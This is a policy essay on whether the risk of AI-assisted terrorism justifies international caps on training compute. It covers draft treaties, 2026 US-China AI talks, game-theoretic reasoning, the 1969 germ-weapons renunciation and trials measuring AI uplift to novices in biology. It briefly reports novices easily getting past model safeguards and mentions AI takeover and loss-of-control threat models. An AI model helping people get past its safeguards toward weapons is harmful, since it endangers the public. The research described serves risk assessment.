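# Is preventing terrorist weapons a good reason for states to cap AI training compute?

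## What is the argument, and what would a compute cap limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from large amounts of data to write text, program computers and answer scientific questions. The skills that make them useful to a vaccine laboratory or a software company could also help a terrorist group build a biological weapon or break into the controls of a power grid. Rival governments all have reason to fear such misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act under the lawful authority of a state.

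Researchers have proposed restraining AI with an international compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the amount of computation used to train any one model. A cap would act before a dangerous model existed, and it would bind careful and careless developers equally, but it would also be burdensome. According to one argument, fear of terrorism is not much of a reason to accept that burden, because less burdensome measures address the same danger. These include safeguards on models in use, control over who gets access to them, and cooperation between states to keep weapons materials from terrorists.

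### Compute, weights and uplift

Developers train a model by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single elementary calculation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3, and training compute is the total for the whole process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures how many of these operations hardware performs per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip in this literature, performs a little under 10^15 per second in a common number format.

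Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use training compute as a proxy for risk. They admit that the proxy is indirect, but a regulator can measure compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The proxy's weakness is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold each year.

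What training leaves behind is a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. A leading model has hundreds of billions of them or more. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps that copy. Anthropic's Claude is an example: users send their questions to servers that Anthropic or its partners run, and the company can refuse a request, watch for misuse or shut an account. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. (An open-source model goes further, with the code, training data and documentation released too, though people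 disagree about exactly how much the term requires.)

Weapons uplift is the amount by which an AI model increases someone's ability to make or use a weapon. Suppose researchers give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and a model. If 30 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second succeed, the uplift on that task is ten percentage points. A model that only repeats what is in textbooks provides no uplift, even if its answers sound alarming, because people can get that information without it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Failing to rule out uplift is a weaker finding than measuring it.

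### How a cap would work

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. States would ban larger runs by companies and by their own agencies. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and use only training methods on an approved list. Training could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Anyone could carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission.

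A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and without this rule a developer could keep improving one of them. The technical body that runs the agreement could also grant exceptions to the main limit, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

Nobody can count FLOP from outside a building, so enforcement would work through chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. This threshold is based on how long training would take. Running at a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored band, but would need a long time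 to break the ban. States would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research into better training methods, since the threefold yearly gain would otherwise weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is a hundred times the ban's limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less, according to company figures that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Other drafts are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch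 a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, and the strict caps among them range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A compute cap could therefore force new models to use far less compute than today's largest, or allow them to use somewhat more. A loose cap would require little sacrifice from states, since they could still build models stronger than today's, while a tight cap would require a large one.

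Even the tight cap would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement could stop people from using models whose weights are already public, though an agreement could stop them from training those models much further.

### What the proposals are for

This draft is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than terrorism. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence, for the agreement's purposes, as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also list cyberattacks and novel biological weapons in the hands of malicious actors among the dangers of advanced AI, but they rank these lower, as catastrophes humanity could probably survive. They think humanity might not survive a system that nobody can stop and whose goals diverge from human ones. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse, so people who don't worry about such systems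 might still support it.

That last remark is why the argument about terrorism is worth having, because a government that finds talk of superintelligence far-fetched could still be asked to sign to keep weapons from terrorists. Would it have good reason to sign?

Two years earlier, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had published a shorter draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its "Moratorium Threshold" was also 10^24 FLOP, and developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have had to show that they followed safety rules. States would have met at least once a year to revise these thresholds, which the drafters expected to fall as methods improved. The draft lacks many of the 2025 draft's mechanisms; states would have reported their own large concentrations of chips and promised to negotiate an inspection agency later. But it is stricter in one respect, because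 it prohibits possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. As worded, it would therefore apply to existing models above the threshold and to anyone's copies of them.

Misuse is a small part of Miotti and Wasil's case. The preamble names both uncontrolled AI and "human misuse" as possible sources of risk to global security, and the introduction cites testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that systems enabling biological weapons were likely within two to three years. States would also have to report to the UN Security Council any individual or group they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. The rest of the case concerns extinction, loss of control and a race between companies to build machines that outperform people. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same autumn, recommends the same 10^24 limit, "around the size of ChatGPT",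 to address the risk of extinction.

More recent proposals have the same emphasis, and none rests mainly on terrorism. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of their computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They want to delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year and use the time to prevent an AI takeover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers a different measure, how well a model predicts text, and is concerned with AI that improves itself without human oversight. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the acceleration of biological and chemical weapons among the risks, along with disinformation, economic upheaval and loss of control.

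### The argument step by step

The case against counting on terrorism as a reason for a cap has four premises.

1. Rival states share an interest in denying terrorists biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.
2. A compute cap costs each state the economic and military value of the stronger models it gives up.
3. Downstream measures, which act on the use of a finished model, on its users or on the materials a weapon needs, remove most of the danger without that cost.
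4. A cap adds little to those measures.

Therefore terrorism alone is a weak reason for states to adopt a cap.

The closest published argument to this one is in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They hold that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, just as great powers have long had an interest in keeping uranium from terrorists. They also expect AI to become a foundation of economic strength and military power, which is essentially premise 2. (Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo beneficial uses of AI, burden industry and surrender the American lead.) Against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safeguards on models, better protection of weights against theft, and tracking of advanced chips so that smugglers cannot deliver them to rogue groups, but they do not recommend a limit on training.

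They are only partial allies, though. They do not claim that downstream measures are enough by themselves, since tracking chips is an upstream measure that acts before a model exists. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development for other reasons. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. These are reasons to doubt that states would keep such an agreement, but they leave open how much it would be worth to states if they did.

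Let H be the expected harm from AI-assisted terrorism if nobody does anything about it. If downstream measures remove a share d of H, and a cap removes a share c of what remains, the cap prevents c × (1 − d) × H of harm. States should weigh this benefit against the value of the models they give up. With invented values of H = 100 and c = 0.3, the cap prevents 3 units of harm if d is 0.9 and 24 units if d is 0.2.

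The argument therefore depends heavily on d, which is premise 3. It also depends on c, because the failure of other measures does not justify a cap that does little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods dramatically, which is one reason to doubt that a cap would do much. A large H makes the argument harder to defend. If the harm includes an engineered pandemic, the tenth that downstream measures miss could still outweigh a great deal of lost economic growth, and stopping "most of the danger" would not be reassuring. Scher and colleagues also suggest that biological weapons may be a case where attack is cheap and adequate defence infeasible.

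Premise 3 also depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Refusals, monitoring and account bans work because every request passes through servers that the developer or its partners control. Publishing the weights removes most of that protection, and the main safeguard left downstream is control over materials and equipment.

### A weak reason is still a reason

Even if all four premises are granted, they show only that a cap prevents some harm, as long as c is above zero and some danger remains, and that a state should therefore adopt one if it has no drawbacks. "Weak" means that this benefit alone is small compared with the drawbacks. A loose cap with almost no drawbacks might be justified by this benefit alone, if it still prevented some harm.

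The conclusion also doesn't show that caps are a bad idea, since there may be other reasons for them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat terrorism as one of three separate threats, alongside rival states and AI systems that escape human control, and either of the others might justify a cap even if terrorism does not. Scher and colleagues base their draft on loss of control, so they could accept every premise above without changing it. Military rivalry could also be a reason for a cap, if each of two states would give up a more powerful model on condition that the other did the same. Premise 3 has no equivalent in that case, because a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a weapon doesn't stop a government from using its own models against a rival.

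## Do rival states share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists?

No major government argues that terrorists should have biological or nuclear weapons, and in 2004 the UN Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Premise 1 therefore seems true, but it doesn't specify which AI policy aim the rivals share. They might both want to keep powerful AI models from terrorists, or they might both want AI to advance more slowly, including their own, so that there is less for terrorists to get hold of. A compute cap would directly serve the second aim, but the first would justify a cap only if no less restrictive measure could achieve it. The United States and China train most of the world's leading models, and their dealings in 2026 give some evidence of which aim they hold.

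### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in existing software. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to attack banks and markets. On 14 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about a planned protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, said he did not want to "stifle innovation", and doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. The protocol he described concerned who gets to use powerful models, and he offered nothing that would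 make American models weaker.

The Chinese announcement was vaguer. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to open an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House's account dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. So the evidence from May that the two governments meant to stop non-state actors is mostly Bessent's spoken remarks.

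Over the summer American analysts disagreed about how much the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls on chips to keep the American lead as large as possible. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, thought such agreements far too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each country acting on what it learned for its own reasons. Their precedent was a 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's.

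A week before the next summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss. In line with that judgment, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and raised the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

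The September summit in Washington produced the firmest text of the year. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The quoted passage does not mention terrorists or weapons. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it. Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and presented a voluntary accord among six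 American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The official Chinese account, reprinted in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for lasting human control over it, but does not mention guardrails or non-state actors.

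Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

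The governments agreed in writing to talk and to have a way of reaching each other when something went wrong. The aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors appears only in the remarks of one American official. That is thin evidence of a shared interest, but the aim's absence from the written agreement is also weak evidence against one, since summit statements are short and "security risks" could easily include terrorism. Xi also praised the two countries' cooperation against drug trafficking and online fraud in Shenzhen, so they can evidently work together against non-state criminals while competing over nearly everything else. Neither government offered to limit its own models, and the American government moved in the opposite direction.

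### The aim in the unofficial talks

Participants in unofficial talks can be more explicit than governments. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Four of its participants wrote short essays on misuse by non-state actors.

In the lead essay of *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for models in use, including limits on what a model will produce about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Without common rules, a terrorist refused by one country's models could turn to the other's, a problem Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and set up emergency lines in case a group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's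 work. These measures all deal with finished models or their users, and none limits training.

Michael O'Hanlon, the second American contributor, supports the proposals but doubts that they are enough. Biological laboratories and computers do not need the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier to verify, and efforts to design inspections for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have failed. (The largest data centres are more distinctive than laboratories, so a compute cap might be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons.) O'Hanlon expects cooperation against terrorists to succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a political settlement. If he is right, rival states cannot act on their common interest in stopping terrorists without also addressing their rivalry.

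The Chinese contributors think rival states can share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists, at least partly. Qi Haotian says cooperation must address specific high-risk uses rather than politics, begin with small steps, and leave room for economic development. The last condition rules out much of what a cap would do, because Qi prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

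Zheng Lefeng, the most explicit of the four, says the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep non-state actors away from the most dangerous capabilities and the inputs that enable them. Zheng thinks this makes the subject easier than most for two hostile governments, since they can leave aside ideology and the balance of power. Zheng's model is the nuclear nonproliferation system, which made materials hard to obtain, made each government responsible for the companies and people within its borders, and established that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

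But Zheng also admits that AI is too cheap and too widespread for quantitative limits or control of materials to work as they did for uranium. Zheng would presumably doubt a compute cap for the same reason, since it is a quantitative limit. Yet if advanced models spread as easily as the essay describes, keeping them from terrorists will also be hard, and Zheng's remedies (safety standards, agreed red lines and work through the United Nations) are much looser than guarding a stock of uranium. Zheng clearly explains what the two states want but doesn't establish that they can get it without restraining themselves.

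All four wrote for a project devoted to cooperation between the two countries, and none speaks for a government. Still, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* records similar positions from other Chinese scholars around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and wanted narrow work on shared risks, including non-state actors' growing ability to mount cyber and biological attacks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not let the United States bring it under rules written by Washington alone. That same week, Bessent promised to write American practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". The two sides may both want to keep these weapons from terrorists and still disagree over whose rules to use.

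The most concrete joint text concerns biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement after unofficial talks between the two countries. They call on all countries to treat preventing non-state misuse of biology as a shared priority, to build technical guardrails into AI tools for biology, and to require companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and customers. None of their seven requests concerns training compute. One goes beyond controlling access and asks that nobody ever create "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. That restraint would apply to governments as much as to terrorists, though governments would give up very little by accepting it.

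### Why denial is easier to agree on than restraint

Suppose two rival states each consider a rule that DNA manufacturers must screen their customers. A state that adopts the rule loses 1 unit but spares each state 3 units of expected harm from terrorism. (These numbers and those that follow are invented.) If both adopt it, each gains 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. A state that acts alone still gains 3 − 1 = 2, so each has reason to adopt the rule whatever the other does.

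Chan's arbitrage problem complicates this. If terrorists can order from the other country, a rule in one country might spare each state only half a unit, and a state that acts alone ends up half a unit worse off. Each state therefore wants assurance that the other will act. But once both had rules, neither would gain by dropping its own, because its benefit would fall from 5 units to half a unit. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which trust and information can be enough to produce cooperation.

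A compute cap creates different incentives. Suppose that if both states keep a cap, each avoids 3 units of harm but loses 2 units of benefit from models it can't build, for a net gain of 1. Suppose also that a state that secretly trains a stronger model while its rival obeys the cap gains 10 units of economic and military advantage, and that the rival loses 10.

| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival breaks the cap |
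|---|---|---|
| State keeps the cap | 1 | −10 |
| State breaks the cap | 10 | 0 |

Each entry gives the state's own result. In this prisoner's dilemma, breaking the cap is better in both columns, so two states that reason this way both break it and get 0, although both would have preferred 1. Inspections could change the outcome by catching a cheat before it gained an advantage, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on them. A loose cap might also change the outcome if breaking it brought little advantage.

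Even if both states complied fully, a cap would alter the balance between them, because the leader would have to stop at the cap while the follower could catch up to it. The leader would therefore lose more, and Bessent's repeated insistence on the American lead suggests that Washington would see that loss as very large. Customer screening has no comparable effect on either country's position.

Some measures against terrorists, however, do affect the balance between rival states. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued that safety talks are worth having because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and it gives them a reason to disclose less. Cyber defence is even harder to share. A software flaw that a terrorist could exploit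 may also be useful to an intelligence agency, so a state that tells a rival about it may lose the use of it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's programme to help organisations repair the flaws that Mythos could find included no Chinese institutions at its launch, and it later grew to 150 participants in 15 countries.

### Limits of the shared interest

Rival states share a stronger interest in preventing engineered pandemics than in preventing local attacks. A contagious engineered disease could cross any border, so China has a strong reason to stop a group planning to release one in Chicago. It has much less at stake in an attack on an American power company. In May the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their software, which was mainly an American problem. Qi adds that many poorer countries are more exposed than China or the United States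 to AI-assisted crime and disinformation, and have fewer means of responding. A measure that addresses all these threats together will therefore matter more to some states than to others.

Some governments also arm groups that other governments call terrorists. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan rebels shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and later tried to buy them back. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that doing the same with nuclear weapons would be reckless, because there are few possible sponsors and investigators would probably trace an attack to the right one. A state that expects exposure and retaliation has a strong reason to keep such weapons to itself. Cyberattacks are harder to attribute and usually less destructive, and governments already work with criminal hackers or tolerate them. A state may sincerely oppose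 hackers who attack its own banks while protecting those who attack its rival's. The cyber part of premise 1 is therefore the weakest.

Suspicion is a particular problem in biology. To make a vaccine or test a detector, researchers may have to work with the same organisms that a weapons programme would use. The Biological Weapons Convention permits such work for protective purposes but has no inspectorate to check what the work is for. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The US State Department now assesses that Russia has an offensive programme and raises concerns about Chinese military research. Russia and China deny the charges and make accusations about American laboratories in return.

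In these conditions, an offer to compare findings on what AI models can do in biology may look like an attempt to learn about the other side's work. Suspicion obstructs a cap even more, because a cap worth having would need foreign inspectors. A government can make its own companies screen customers without admitting inspectors, and customers in the rival state face the same checks there whether or not the two governments trust each other.

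### The renunciation of 1969

President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is hard to reconcile with the view that states only ever restrict third parties. On 25 November 1969, during the Cold War, he announced that the United States would give up these weapons and confine its research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return, and at least some of the people who urged him to do it feared that cheap weapons would spread.

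The biologist Matthew Meselson made that argument most forcefully, in a paper he sent in September 1969 to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He reasoned that germ weapons added little to the power of the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, but would add far more to that of a small country without them. By developing germ weapons and treating them as legitimate, he argued, the United States was helping to create a threat to itself. The case for capping compute to prevent terrorism has the same form, since a powerful state would give something up so that weaker actors never have it.

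Fear of proliferation was one of several motives for Nixon's decision, according to *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002), which draws on declassified records. Officials also doubted that commanders could use the weapons reliably, regarded nuclear weapons as a sufficient deterrent, and hoped to answer criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In his announcement, Nixon cited the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons and the danger of global epidemics, but made no argument about cheap weapons reaching other countries. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled a blunter explanation, that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were nearly alone in wanting to keep an offensive programme.

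This evidence suggests only that fear of proliferation helped the case for giving up a weapon that most of the government already thought it could do without. The proliferation that worried Meselson was also mainly to small states, and terrorists played little part in the debate.

A useful comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Nixon had ratified one day earlier, on 24 November 1969. Under the treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The spread of nuclear weapons was at least as frightening as the spread of germ weapons, but both superpowers valued their own arsenals too much to give them up. They cooperated to deny the weapon to others while continuing to compete with each other.

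Low military value therefore explains much of the difference between 1969 and a compute cap. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work on a large scale, but their value to the United States was low because it had nuclear weapons, which were better. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but evidently judged the matter differently. The most capable AI models have no such substitute, and governments expect them to be useful in war, intelligence and almost every industry. A state that gave them up would have to rely on weaker models, while its rival might not.

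The 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was also easy for the United States to carry out alone. Nixon told Americans that it would not leave them vulnerable to an enemy who failed to follow, and the huge Soviet programme that continued never overturned the nuclear balance. The renunciation left civilian biology almost untouched, so hospitals and drug companies gave up nothing. A compute cap would stop the training of medical models as well as models that might help a terrorist, unless somebody granted an exception. In these respects the agreement on mirror life is more like the 1969 renunciation than a compute cap is, because it asks states to give up one thing they have little use for.

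A government could still come to value powerful models less. When Nixon renounced germ weapons, he argued publicly that they might escape the control of whoever used them. A leader who came to believe the same of very capable AI might accept a cap for that reason, even if terrorists never used a model.

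## How much do AI models help a terrorist build a weapon?

The United States and China may both want to keep weapons from terrorists, but neither will give up much to remove a small danger. The size of that danger (H, the expected harm if nobody acts) depends on how many groups try to build such weapons, how often they would succeed with a model's help, and how many people a success would kill. Most of the research is about how much models help, and most of that is about biological weapons, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than a small group could kill in any other way.

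### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest way to measure how much a model could help is to give it an exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that come up in a virus laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities. A developer can repeat an exam on every new model, and a very low score is fairly good evidence that a novice could learn little from the model. A high score is harder to interpret, because a novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to act on a right one.

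Expert red-teaming comes closer to real misuse. Specialists play the attacker, question the model for hours or days, and judge how useful its help would have been. A single conversation can prove that a model gives dangerous help. But without a comparison group, nobody knows how well the same specialists would have done with a search engine, and if the model gives little help, they may just have prompted it poorly.

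A randomised trial compares volunteers assigned by chance to work with or without an AI model. This directly measures how much the model helps, but it is slow and expensive, the volunteers can't ethically make the actual weapon, and they aren't terrorists.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (recounted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). He is right about AI systems in general, but a good trial can put an upper limit on how much a particular model helps particular people with a particular task, and the lower that limit is, the more reassuring the result.

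### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 with the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

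Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. The organisers told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and they could not ask other people for help. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

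The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The table gives the results as risk ratios, which are the success rate with a model divided by the rate without one, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

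| Task | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

A confidence interval shows roughly which true effects fit the data, and the one in the last row is very wide. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without a model, a ratio of 0.24 would mean that under 2 per cent succeed with one, and a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17 per cent do. So few people finished that the results could hardly show which was closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36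 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models succeeded in growing cells more often than those without (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant across all participants, but it was among the 128 who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The researchers also split the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

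This trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against any effect, and people who cite it as proof that AI doesn't help novices are claiming too much. Mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if beginners mainly need to see how a skilled person handles living cells. The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot, and often gave wrong sequences when people had to choose DNA fragments for assembly. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident in them, while people without models came to believe more strongly that one would have helped.

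### Why novices did better at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had models and some had only the internet; ten worked under both conditions on different problems. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

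On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI models scored an average of 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no AI. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Both trials used models from the same few months, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the trials measured success differently. The computer study graded answers, so a participant could do well by copying the model's. On many of its tests, the models scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory study, participants had to produce healthy cells or virus, which took more than a correct answer.

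Having more time may also reduce the advantage of using a model. Someone with eight weeks and a search engine can find much of what a model would have given them on the first day, so the model's speed has only a weak effect on the final success rate. One exception in the computer study fits this explanation. On a long virology design problem, novices with models scored 0.534 and novices without them scored 0.582. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. However, an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

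A terrorist would have to plan an attack as well as do laboratory work. In 2023, RAND, an American policy institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack and found no significant benefit from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those by people with only the internet. The samples were tiny, but the result was one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter protections.

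Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran a much larger version, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They had 527 people with little or no relevant training write attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and they no longer did after Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters.

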